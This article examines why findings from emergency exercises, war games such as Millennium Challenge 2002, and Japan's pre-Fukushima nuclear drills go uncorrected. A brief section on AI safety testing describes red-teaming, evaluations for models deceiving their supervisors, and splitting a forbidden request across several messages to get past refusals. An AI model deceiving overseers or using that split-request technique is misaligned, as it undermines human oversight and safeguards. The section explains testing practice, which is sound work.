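# Lessons observed but not learned in exercises, drills and AI safety tests

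## How an exercise finding is supposed to become a change

A lesson observed but not learned is a weakness that an organization has recorded after an exercise or a real emergency but has not corrected. The problem has long existed in the armed forces, the emergency services and the nuclear industry, which all rehearse for events they hope will not happen.

An exercise is a planned simulation of an emergency or a conflict. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through what they would do. In a full-scale exercise, crews deploy with real vehicles, actors play the casualties, and controllers introduce new problems on a schedule. In a drill, which is narrower, people repeat one procedure, such as fighting a fire, usually against a set standard. Organizations use exercises and drills to give staff practice and to find out whether their plans work while a failure does little harm. These aims can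 conflict, since people who have come to practice may discover that someone is grading them.

Testing a plan is worth the money only if someone then fixes the problems the test exposed, and governments have written manuals on how to do that. In the United States, the standard text is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal doctrine for designing, running and evaluating exercises. Its British counterpart is the UK Resilience Academy's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2024), which also covers lessons from real emergencies. The two use different terms but describe much the same process for turning a finding into a change.

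### One finding, step by step

In an invented example, a county runs a flood exercise. Halfway through, the fire commander on the riverbank orders an evacuation and calls the ambulance crews on the radio channel the two services share, but nobody answers.

The finding begins with an evaluator, whose only job is to watch. Under HSEEP, the evaluator carries a guide, written before the exercise, that lists what the players should achieve. Each target names a task, its scale and a time limit. The target here is to reach the ambulance crews at three sites within five minutes of an evacuation order. The evaluator notes that the order went out at 10:42, that three calls got no reply, and that contact came at 10:57, when a firefighter walked over to the nearest ambulance. Contact took 15 minutes instead of the five allowed, which gives the evaluator a measurable gap and not just an impression that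 communications were poor.

Right after the exercise, the players hold a "hotwash", an open discussion with a facilitator, and the controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. In the hotwash, a paramedic mentions that the ambulance service reprogrammed its radios in the spring, which the evaluator on the riverbank could not have seen. The UK Resilience Academy advises organizations to collect observations by at least two methods, such as individual forms and a group debrief, which makes such details more likely to surface.

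Evaluators then analyze the causes. Under HSEEP, they are supposed to look for the most basic reason an expected action did not happen. The crews did not answer because their radios no longer carried the channel. A contractor had left it out when loading a new channel list, because nobody had asked the fire service which channels it relied on. No procedure required anyone to ask. An agency that stops at the first of these causes buys new radios. Tracing them all leads to a rule about changing channel lists, which is cheaper and more likely to work.

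The evaluation team then drafts the after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and makes recommendations. HSEEP pairs it with an improvement plan that lists every corrective action. The exercise director sends the draft to the participating organizations, whose senior leaders review and confirm it, so the agencies it criticizes can influence the final text.

The UK Resilience Academy suggests scoring findings to decide how much effort each deserves. Officials rate how likely the problem is to recur and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 5, and add the two ratings. The dead channel will recur in every joint operation until someone acts (5), and it is a significant failure of capability (4), so it scores 9 out of 10. Officials may also decide not to act on a lesson, and can record their reasons in a register.

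A corrective action needs an owner and a deadline, and HSEEP provides for an after-action meeting at which the participants agree on both. The entry for the radios might require that by September 1 the ambulance service's communications manager restore the shared channel to every set, and that both services sign a procedure under which neither changes its channel list without the other's written consent. The British guidance distinguishes the "lesson owner", the organization that identified the problem, from the "implementation action owner", the one that has to fix it. Here the fire service found the fault, but the ambulance service must pay for the fix, and the fire chief has no power to order it to. The guidance therefore calls for senior leaders with enough authority to push a change through.

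The last step is a retest. In September the two services run a short radio check. The following year they hold another flood exercise with different crews, and an evaluator times the call again. If the commander gets through within five minutes, the repair has worked. The UK Resilience Academy has a stricter standard and calls learning "embedded" only when the change has lasted and has held up in both real and simulated emergencies.

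HSEEP has three pages on what follows the after-action meeting, including a single paragraph on tracking. The British text devotes two of its four stages to this period. But it describes itself as "non-statutory and non-mandatory", and HSEEP leaves participating organizations to set their own process and timetable for corrective actions.

### Why practitioners separate "observed" from "learned"

A lesson observed, or identified, is a weakness that somebody has recorded but nobody has yet corrected. It becomes a lesson learned once somebody has corrected it and a later test or event has shown that the correction works. The dead radio channel is a lesson observed when the county publishes its report, and it remains one through the contract negotiations, the reprogramming and the signing of the new procedure, until the retest shows that the fix works.

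Many organizations print "lessons learned" on the covers of their reports. *Learning from Disaster Events and Exercises in Civil Protection Organizations* (Prior and Roth, 2016), a study for the Swiss civil protection office, uses "lessons identified" instead because organizations so often fail to carry the lessons out. A responder told Donahue and Tuohy (*Lessons We Don't Learn*, 2006) that writing after-action reports takes a lot of time and makes people feel they have learned, although the lessons never reach the training program.

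*Learning the Lessons from Major Incidents* (Coles, 2014) describes a radio problem that recurred on the London Underground. During the 1987 fire at King's Cross station, responders below ground could not talk to those on the surface, and the public inquiry made technical recommendations. Nobody had fully carried them out when bombers attacked the Underground in 2005, and responders had much the same problem again.

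A finding can drop off the path in at least four ways:

- Scripting: the planners fix events or the outcome in advance, for instance by assuming that the radios work, and so the fault never shows.
- Fear of embarrassment: people see the fault but leave it out of the report, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could act on it.
- A missing owner: the report records the fault plainly, but no person or body has the duty, the authority and the money to repair it.
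- Ritual: the organization holds the drill because a rule requires it, and the result, good or bad, changes nothing.

### What researchers have found

Donahue and Tuohy wanted to know whether American emergency services identify the same lessons again and again, and if so, why. They informally interviewed experienced responders, read government reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, and then spent a day with eleven incident managers, most of them chiefs, who between them had worked on the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. The reports and the managers agreed closely that problems recurred in command, communications, planning, resource management and dealings with the public.

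The managers blamed weaknesses at every step. Agencies rarely analyzed causes, and they gave crews too little practice, so crews went back to their old habits under stress. Agencies seldom tested for improvement and relied instead on noticing it. Political attention had usually moved on by the time a report appeared. The managers were especially blunt about exercises, which they found punitive. One said people stay away because they are "afraid they'll be tested, that they'll make mistakes, and that they'll be embarrassed". Officials who take part too often announce a success, and their agencies then fail to get the money that an honest report might have brought.

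Donahue and Tuohy also recorded a case of fast learning. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, police tactical teams across the United States changed their procedure for an active gunman within eighteen months. The managers credited frightened parents, a police department that admitted its mistake, and a channel that carried the new procedure to every force. Firefighters got rapid intervention teams only after five years and a number of deaths, although many in the field already knew the teams were necessary.

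All this comes from a small, hand-picked group, and Donahue and Tuohy call their work exploratory. They read the reports without a formal coding scheme and left out reports on exercises, so their claims about exercises rest largely on the testimony of eleven people.

For *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012) selected 91 reports from a national database, covering the public health response to the 2009–2010 H1N1 influenza pandemic and to three hurricanes. They kept 67 for the final review, and two reviewers coded each one independently. They extracted 179 statements describing difficulties in coordinating emergency operations. Of these, 23 percent concerned confusion over roles and 17 percent concerned poor knowledge or use of the standard command system. Similar themes came up for the pandemic and the hurricanes,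 although these were very different kinds of emergency.

Savoia and colleagues found that many recommendations were too general to carry out. One agency wrote that it needed to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but could not describe what would be in it. Many reports also did not analyze root causes. Nobody can give such a finding an owner or a deadline, because it isn't clear what the owner would have to do. The study covers only real events, and it counts the problems reported rather than the fixes made.

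Reports on exercises may well be worse than reports on real events. Patel (2019), in *Quality Assessment of After Action Reports*, scored 38 public health reports on eleven criteria of method, such as using several sources and checking conclusions with participants. The average was about 5 points out of 22, with reports on real events averaging 6.6 and reports on exercises 3. The scores depend on how the method is described in each report, and Patel allows that some authors may have worked carefully but left out the details. The gap between real events and exercises is harder to explain that way, and Patel suspects that agencies put less effort into learning from a simulation.

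Prior and Roth did look at what happened after the report. They studied four real events and three exercises, using documents and help from six experts who knew the cases. The events were the 2011 terrorist attacks in Norway, the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa and a solar storm that narrowly missed the Earth in 2012. The exercises covered a flood in Britain, a simulated ferry accident in Scandinavia and a nuclear plant near New York City. In many cases organizations identified lessons clearly, but Prior and Roth rarely saw those lessons change practice. One exception was the American nuclear program, where regulation compelled operators to act. Organizations also changed much faster after real events than after exercises. Prior and Roth attribute part of the problem to organizations treating the lesson itself as the product, so that work on it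 ends once it is written down.

The British case shows lessons being followed through, at least in part. After severe floods in 2007, an independent review demanded changes. In 2011 the government ran Exercise Watermark, a full retest with about 20,000 participants at a cost of roughly £1.8 million, to check whether the changes had been made and had helped. The exercise found new faults, including rescue equipment spread across many organisations that did not know what the others held, and the government published its plans for dealing with them the next year. Seven cases chosen for their relevance to Swiss risks cannot show how common such follow-through is.

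### Counting completed repairs

Audits come closer to measuring how often findings lead to changes. The clearest count concerns Cyber Storm, a simulation of simultaneous cyber attacks that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in 2006. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked what DHS had done about the lessons, and its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) concluded that DHS still needed to address them fully. After about two years, DHS had completed 43 of 66 remedial steps (65 percent), started 16 and planned 7, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog agency cites flaws in DHS cybersecurity program* (2008). The 16 under way had no target date for completion. Completing a step also does not show that the problem is fixed, which a later test would have to confirm.

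The figures for the big national exercises are less complete. One of these exercises, Top Officials 4, produced 54 corrective actions, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2010) found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) built the ten relevant ones into its 2009 exercise. FEMA kept the database of actions, but only the participating federal bodies could track them, which the inspector general called a barrier to the whole program. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) was still urging FEMA to manage, track and validate corrective actions better. GAO audited five departments and found that some actions from the 2010 and 2011 national exercises were still open in November 2014. It also found that departments monitored their own actions but did not report the information.

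The record for real disasters is no better. GAO reported in 2020 that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 percent of the disasters of 2017 through 2019 and had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions. DHS has since set up two systems to prioritize and follow up such reports, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which still warned that the benefits of national exercises could be lost without more accountability. These exercises take place every two years, and the current one runs from April 2026 into 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The results are not public, according to Legis1's summary of that paper, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the findings has been fixed.

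This leaves a large gap in the evidence. The famous cases of ignored exercises are famous because a disaster followed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, for example, went back to a 2016 pandemic exercise because a pandemic came. No inquiry would have asked about the radios in the invented example if the county had fixed them, or if it had left them broken through twenty dry years. Investigators mostly see findings that somebody neglected and an emergency then exposed, so even a long list of such cases cannot give the rate at which organizations fail to act. To measure that rate, researchers would have to follow every finding from a program's exercises in a given year, whatever happened afterwards. The Cyber Storm audit did something like this for one exercise. A well-documented disaster can show the step at which a particular finding was lost, because an inquiry can demand the drafts, minutes and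 emails.

### How AI developers test their models

Companies that build large AI models also look for failures before releasing them. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, tries to make the model do things it should refuse to do. In AI safety evaluations, which are more structured, testers give the model a fixed series of tasks to measure whether it can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or tends to behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it. The developer reports the results in a system card, published at release, which is roughly the counterpart of the after-action report. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which results require which safeguards or a halt. If a red team finds that a forbidden request gets through when split across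 several messages, the developer might train the model further or add a filter that screens whole conversations, then test the fix by attacking again. Government institutes and outside firms also test some models, but the developer usually decides what to repair and when to release.

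## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game steered to a set result

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week war game in which US forces fought an imaginary state on the Persian Gulf. It cost $250 million, took two years to prepare and involved about 13,500 people at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. The US side won, but the retired Marine general who commanded the enemy force complained that the organizers had fixed the result. The organizers later admitted this in a final report that the public could not read for about ten years.

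The general, Paul Van Riper, set out his complaint in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated August 12, three days before the exercise ended. He classified it secret. Nate Jones, then at a nonprofit that pursues government records, requested it in 2013. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). For each restriction on his side, Van Riper rated the damage it would do to the test and usually gave the controllers' reason for it. He rated several as minor, which makes the rest of his list more credible.

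### The promise of free play

Congress mandated the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command ran it. The command was responsible for getting the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight as one force. It wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", an approach meant to finish in weeks what had taken months.

Myers (2002), one of the command's analysts, explained the hypothesis in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. A permanent joint headquarters would draw on an "operational net assessment", an analysis that treats the enemy as a system and predicts how it will respond to each American action. The headquarters would then plan "effects-based operations", which aim to change the enemy's behavior by any available means, including diplomacy and financial pressure, instead of only wearing down its forces. With these tools, the US military of 2007 should be able to quickly defeat "a determined 2007 enemy".

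The hypothesis therefore required a determined enemy, and the command promised to supply one. "This is free play," General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters on July 18. "The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here." In free play, each side acts as it chooses and takes the consequences. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) reported the same day that Kernan also expected some of the things under test to fail, though he thought most would work.

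Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officers involved, gives the fullest account of the affair in *Millennium Challenge*. Van Riper had reason to be wary after the command's game of the previous year. In that game, Zenko writes, controllers told him that the US side had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although its commander had never learned where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he got a promise that the next exercise would be free and honest.

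*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that independent analysts had by then recommended scrapping the concepts altogether after seeing them in smaller trials, and that the command responded by replacing those analysts with its own. Anderson served in Van Riper's force, so this is one side's account.

### The strike on the fleet

Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the US side, which had about 350 people. Van Riper's side had 90. A control group under another retired general, Gary Luck, refereed and could intervene.

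Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of his country. The US side sent him a list of eight demands with a deadline of 10 a.m. on July 27. By his account, he tried twice to open talks, without success. The US government had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they materialized, and early on the day of the deadline a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait into the Gulf. He concluded that the Americans would attack whatever he did, so he decided to attack first.

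Van Riper gave US eavesdroppers little to hear by sending his most sensitive messages by courier and having control towers signal to aircraft with lights. His forces then fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the system that tracks and intercepts incoming missiles. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in five or ten minutes.

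The simulated strike had sunk the fleet in the Gulf, but troops at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at Fort Irwin in California were waiting to support it with a real landing as part of the exercise. Kernan therefore told the controllers to refloat the ships.

### Nineteen ships or four

Van Riper compared two assessments of the damage from the simulated hits. One was the controllers' official ruling. The other came from a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships, who had commanded the unit that teaches damage control and firefighting to crews in the Pacific. The officer judged which ships the hits would have destroyed or put out of action.

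Jones (2024) writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the US side lost 19 ships in the attack (16 in 2002 press reports), including its aircraft carrier, but that the controllers let only four losses stand. None of the four was a major warship or an amphibious ship. The controllers listed several ships as fully operational even though the naval officer had put them out of action.

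According to Van Riper, the controllers arrived at the figure of four by working backward from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise", Blue JTF being the US task force. The figure was meant to keep the exercise on schedule, not as an estimate of how the fleet would have fared. He added that the official rulings differed from the simulation's results in the same way throughout the rest of the exercise, on land and in the air.

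The naval officer also checked his own count. Technicians had found a fault in the linked simulations that kept US missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he recounted without any hits from air-launched missiles, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list.

Even so, the larger figure is a poor forecast of a real battle. Kernan explained why in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing on September 17. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes close to the coast, and the simulated fleet moved with them. Ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon were therefore in plain view of the shore, and the recount did not correct for this. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' defenses in the model because the defenses kept firing on simulated civilian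 traffic.

Whichever figure is right, the US staff did not see the attack coming. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn them of such an attack, and they already had some of the evidence. Van Riper quoted an American assessment from July 15 that described his side training to hit a valuable US ship with surface and air weapons almost simultaneously. On July 26 he flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use and noticed no reaction. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, conceded at the September briefing that the assessment had failed. He had known what both sides were doing and had wondered at the time why the staff were missing it, although Bell himself had sensed that something was coming.

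Free play produced that finding, and it bore directly on one of the concepts under test.

### How the controllers took over

From the start, Van Riper's side could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to a US action. The controllers explained that the US side had too few people to run the simulation around the clock.

On the afternoon of July 28 the controllers changed the night rules. Van Riper's ships could no longer move at night, and his ground forces could move but could not start a major fight. At 3:40 the next morning the controllers changed the rules again. Both sides could now reposition, but on land only the US side could start a fight. Van Riper counted three rule changes in three days. He thought the confusion did little harm to the test, but he warned against judging the concepts by anything that happened during the night hours, which made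 up half of every day.

A much bigger change came later on July 29, when Brigadier General Jim Smith, the exercise director, began bypassing Van Riper and sending operational orders directly to his chief of staff, retired colonel George Utter. Utter worked full-time for the command, and Smith was his boss outside the exercise, according to an *Army Times* story quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Van Riper had given his instructions that morning and then found Utter giving the staff different ones. Van Riper stepped down, partly to get Utter out of an impossible position, and stayed on as an adviser.

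Van Riper copied some of the new orders into his report. The live landings were approaching, and simulated air defenses still covered the route. A message sent at 4:10 p.m. laid out a two-phase plan. The surviving batteries would switch on their radars, which would let US forces find them, and then "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If any batteries still worked after that, the staff would turn them off. The sender wrote in capital letters that this might be overkill, but added that a corridor was needed.

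The scripting continued into August. On August 5 the US staff realized they could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands. The controllers told the opposing force to write a surrender for two of them, so that the US side had to attack only the other two. American planners were also hunting the enemy general, whose position had been in the simulation since August 1. US reconnaissance could not find him, so from August 5 the controllers scripted his location day by day. As scheduled, US special forces killed him on August 9.

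Van Riper had also planned to use sarin, a nerve agent, if US troops invaded the mainland. Smith refused, saying it did not fit the personality the organizers had written for the enemy general. When the opposing force asked again on August 1, the controllers refused again, this time saying that the US response would involve secrets above the exercise's classification level.

### Why a scripted victory proves nothing

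A test result supports a concept only if a bad concept would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose an analyst gives effects-based operations an even chance of working, and that in a fair contest the US side would win 80 percent of the time if the concept works and 40 percent if it doesn't. After a win, the analyst's confidence should rise from 50 percent to about 67 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). If the controllers have already decided that the US side will win, a win is certain whether or not the concept works, so the analyst's confidence should stay at 50 percent. These percentages are invented, but a fixed win should leave confidence unchanged whatever numbers are used.

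Scripting therefore leaves even a careful evaluator with no weakness to record, and a summary doesn't show whether a win was fixed or earned. Van Riper said this happened with a planned special operations raid on a terrorist group. By his account, the intelligence came directly from a cell among the controllers, and people only later worked backward to tie the raid to the net assessment database. In the meantime, Bell discussed the raid at length at a review on August 1, and it served as a sign that the assessment could let a small force do the work of a large one. At the September briefing, Cash told reporters that the assessment had persuaded a commander to go after two individuals instead of sending in his conventional forces, and that the commander had emphasized this at the review. This appears to be the same operation. If so, the command was giving journalists a scripted event as an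 example of the concept at work.

Generous assumptions about equipment can also predetermine a result. The US side fired 117 missile-defense interceptors, but it would have had only 50 even if the first 50 had arrived a year ahead of plan. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from the US side's success in shooting down his ballistic missiles.

A well-known precedent is the war game in which Japanese officers rehearsed the 1942 Battle of Midway, which Japan went on to lose. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game, but the umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002).

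### The organizers' defense

The organizers had a serious case, and Van Riper accepted part of it. Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the military needed them for operations after September 11. In a real war, a commander facing a contaminated landing zone would wait for the weather to clear it or land somewhere else. Kernan could do neither, since training areas are limited and the aircraft would have left. A chemical attack on the landing zone in the exercise would have canceled the live landing, and the command would have learned only that it had the aircraft for too little time.

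The restart is even easier to defend. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a player killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. Borger (2002), in *When 'Saddam' won the war*, put this argument to Van Riper, who agreed in principle. According to OODA Loop, Van Riper had expected a reset after sinking the fleet and was preparing his side for another round. He accepted scripting when the aim was to learn something, but he objected in this case because the command had advertised free play as the way to test whether the concepts were sound enough to become doctrine.

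According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002), Pace also argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, in which the organizers change one thing at a time, whereas exercises are "primarily free play". Every test has limits, including those AI developers set for outside testers, and an experimenter may hold some things fixed, but the organizers fixed the enemy's behavior when the hypothesis was about beating a determined enemy. Pace's distinction is also hard to reconcile with Kernan's promise in July, and by September Kernan said he wished he had never used the words "free play".

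The fixed dates justify refloating the ships, clearing a corridor for the live landings and keeping chemical weapons off the landing zones while the aircraft were available. A shortage of operators can justify a nightly pause, but a fair pause would have applied to both sides. The rule of July 29 let only one side start a fight on land, which contradicts the statement by Commander Sandra Irwin, a spokeswoman for the command, that both sides had "worked under similar constraints and requirements".

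The controllers ordered the surrender on the two islands because the US side was not strong enough to take all four, and they scripted the enemy general's location after US reconnaissance had failed to find him. The booking of the aircraft cannot explain either decision, and both hid the kind of weakness the exercise was supposed to reveal. Asked about the orders that bypassed Van Riper, Kernan said that Van Riper had concentrated on his own force and did not know about some of the time limits, but somebody could have told him about them and let him plan around them.

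Although the limit was justified, it meant the live landing could not show that US troops would have got past the air defenses, because the staff had been ready to turn off any that survived. The landing could still show whether aircraft, radios and headquarters worked together. A pure simulation is a better way to test concepts of this kind. Kernan said staff can stop a simulation, turn back the clock and run the fight again until they have enough data, without keeping troops waiting.

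### What the command reported

According to Zenko, after Van Riper's criticisms leaked, senior officials told press conferences that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, where he said that only two of the four main concepts were going forward for approval and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment both needed more work.

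That left the standing headquarters and a group linking it to civilian agencies. An enemy free to choose its own moves matters less for testing these than for testing a way of winning battles. For example, the corps that had trained for the exercise left for Afghanistan in June, and the standing headquarters helped Bell's corps take over before play began, with less than two weeks' notice. No controller had scripted the change.

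But Kernan also insisted that the organizers "did not preconceive anything", and predicted that effects-based operations would become the way the country fights. Others were less careful to distinguish promising ideas from tested ones. SIGNAL Magazine reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" the new concepts. That winter, Myers wrote that there had been significant progress in validating several of them, and described proposals to review military doctrine in light of the results. He mentioned an aggressive opposing force but left out the sinking of the fleet.

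The U.S. Joint Forces Command contradicted itself in its 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The opening calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but a passage that Zenko quotes acknowledges that the controllers restricted the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted", which "ensured a blue team operational victory". Jones found that the report also describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". Officials publicly denied in 2002 that the game was rigged, and the public could not read the admission until about a decade later.

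### What people did with the findings

The technical findings were acted on the most. The command had built a system for about $500,000 that let a commander plan and give orders from an aircraft in flight, and General Tommy Franks, who ran US operations in the Middle East, was having it installed in his own aircraft by September. The exercise also allowed a tool for tracking friendly forces to fail. The Air Force discovered that it stopped working when the aircraft carrying it flew above a certain speed, and engineers began adapting it.

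Bell told Zenko that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy" and that everyone had learned from it. He estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders and never received feedback, although Kernan told reporters that the staff were assessing it with the other data. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan in a note what the military should apply to Iraq, which it invaded the following March. Many participants had noticed how much the exercise resembled the plans for that invasion. Neither Jones nor Zenko produces evidence that the scripted victory changed those plans, and Van Riper's fear that troops would go to war with untested ideas does not prove that they did.

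In January 2008, five small Iranian patrol boats encountered US forces in the Strait of Hormuz. Over the next few days, American officers acknowledged that they were studying the lessons of the 2002 simulation again, according to a news report that a reader quoted on Fabius Maximus.

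## Nuclear emergency drills in Japan and the United States

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the controllers stepped in after the team playing the enemy had started winning. Japan's nuclear emergency planners had less need to intervene during drills because, before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, they chose scenarios that the official plan could already handle. They did this partly to avoid frightening people who lived near the plants. American nuclear plants also hold exercises with nearby communities, but federal evaluators grade them, and local authorities have 120 days to correct a serious failure.

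Japanese officials call these events drills in English, although the large national ones were exercises in which ministers, prefectures and power companies played through a whole scenario. Two official inquiries examined them after the Fukushima accident. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission known as NAIIC, which reported in 2012. The cabinet appointed the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, whose final report covers the history of the drills in a chapter titled *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*.

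### What the drills left out

Japan set up its national system for nuclear emergencies after an uncontrolled chain reaction in 1999 at a fuel plant run by the company JCO. Under the new law, officials from the ministries, the prefecture and the towns would run the response from an "off-site center" near the stricken plant. The emergency zone reached 8 to 10 kilometers from a nuclear power plant. Planners based that distance on the assumptions that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, would leak but not fail, that no cesium would escape, and that several reactors would not fail at once. Yet the Investigation Committee heard that risk studies had estimated releases large enough that people outside the zone would need to take shelter.

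The national drills from fiscal 2000 to 2006 covered a much smaller area, evacuating only people within 1 to 3 kilometers of the plant. They also scheduled the evacuation before any radioactive release. The Investigation Committee heard that this was to win over residents who would not accept leaving after a release. The drills assumed that the containment would hold, and a witness pointed out that there would then be almost no reason to evacuate anyone.

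The last national drill before Fukushima took place in October 2010 at the Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expected a great earthquake. *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, describes a scenario in which a reactor's water supply failed, the reactor lost its cooling, and radioactive material escaped. Fukushima also lost cooling, but the drill began with a broken water system, and participating officials did not have to deal with ruined roads or telephone failures.

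NAIIC concluded that the government had left severe accidents and combined disasters out of its national drills. As the drills grew, NAIIC said, they lost substance and became "cosmetic". The Hamaoka drill supports that conclusion. During it, Prime Minister Naoto Kan formally declared a nuclear emergency. Five months later, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, notified the government that the conditions for a real declaration had been met. Kan took two hours to issue it and, according to NAIIC, was not fully aware that it was the necessary first step.

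### Fear of alarming the neighbors

In 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which wrote the national guidelines, considered a proposal from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the proposal, people living within about 5 kilometers of a plant would evacuate as soon as operators saw that the reactor core was damaged or soon would be, without waiting for a release of radioactive material. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), objected strongly. It argued that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan and that the new zone would make people think the existing precautions were inadequate.

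Shizuyo Kusumi, an NSC member, told the Investigation Committee that NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, had said at a working lunch that May, "Don't wake a sleeping child." Hirose had argued that the public had finally calmed down after the JCO accident and should not be made anxious again. The zone ended up in an appendix to the guidelines.

The two inquiries disagree about whether the NSC itself was afraid. According to NAIIC, the NSC worried that anxious residents might turn against a separate program to burn plutonium fuel. The Investigation Committee found that the NSC had rejected NISA's argument about fear, but postponed the zone because Japan had no system for classifying emergencies by the state of the reactor.

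In July 2007 an earthquake struck Niigata Prefecture, on the Sea of Japan, and started a fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. This showed that an earthquake combined with an emergency at a nuclear plant was a realistic scenario. Government auditors started work within weeks, and the first volume of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' nuclear disaster prevention audit (2008) covered how the state would respond if a large earthquake damaged a nuclear plant.

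NISA drafted guidance for such combined disasters, but other agencies and local governments criticized it. In October 2010, the month of the Hamaoka drill, NISA decided to rely on the existing arrangements instead. It also planned to raise the wider problem with the Cabinet Office, which coordinated disaster policy, and did so on March 8, 2011, three days before the earthquake. The Cabinet Office says the meeting ran out of time, while NISA says the Cabinet Office rejected the topic as irrelevant to the national disaster council. The Investigation Committee could not establish which account was right.

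Niigata had more reason than any other prefecture to rehearse an earthquake and a reactor accident together. Yoichi Funabashi and Kay Kitazawa, who worked on a third, privately organized inquiry, wrote in *Fukushima in review* (2012) that the prefecture planned such a drill in 2010. They say NISA advised that it would cause residents needless anxiety, and the prefecture rehearsed an accident in heavy snow instead. NAIIC wrote more generally that NISA gave only "passive advice" on drills for combined disasters. The Niigata story is less well documented than the 2006 lunch, which has a named witness, but the reasoning is the same in both.

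### Why it was hard to rehearse a failure

Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA at the time of the accident, told the Investigation Committee that officials avoided the words "absolutely safe", but when local people asked whether a plant was safe, they answered that of course it was. He said that if officials then mentioned a remaining risk, even supporters of nuclear power asked why it was still there, and opponents pointed out that this was not what officials had said before.

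A drill simulating a ruptured containment would have raised the same questions in every participating town. The regulator would have had to either admit that its assurances had been too strong or explain why thousands of people were practicing for something it had said could not happen. An AI developer that has called its model safe may be similarly reluctant to publish a bad test result.

Organizations can rehearse a failure without embarrassment if they have not promised that it is impossible. Airlines make no such promise, and when they show passengers how to put on a life jacket before every flight over water, few people conclude that the aircraft is about to crash. Japanese officials had given assurances that ruled out a serious accident, and each year of reassurance made it more awkward to start rehearsing one.

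The industry also had money at stake. NAIIC found that operators and regulators shared an interest in avoiding lawsuits and shutdowns. At meetings on the risks to its nuclear business, TEPCO listed risks such as a loss of public trust and lower operating rates, but never a severe accident. TEPCO explained that another department was responsible for nuclear safety.

Fear does not explain all of these decisions. NISA may have believed that a large release was almost impossible. The Cabinet Office said that it had too few staff to plan for combined disasters and could not decide which combination to plan for. The evidence that fear drove the decision is strong for the evacuation zone in 2006 and weaker for the guidance abandoned in 2010. Where agencies did choose a scenario out of fear, they did more damage than someone does by softening an after-action report, because the drill never produced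 the finding.

### What the missing rehearsal cost

The off-site center for Fukushima Daiichi was about 5 kilometers from the plant. *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, part of the Investigation Committee's interim report, describes how the center failed. The earthquake had blocked roads and cut power and communications. Of the surrounding towns, only Okuma sent its staff, because most of the others were busy with evacuees from the earthquake and tsunami. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, so the staff had to leave after radiation rose on March 14.

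In February 2009, auditors recommended measures such as air filters. NISA adopted a policy of making the centers airtight but took no concrete steps. The finding was in a report and NISA was clearly responsible for acting on it, but nobody made it do so.

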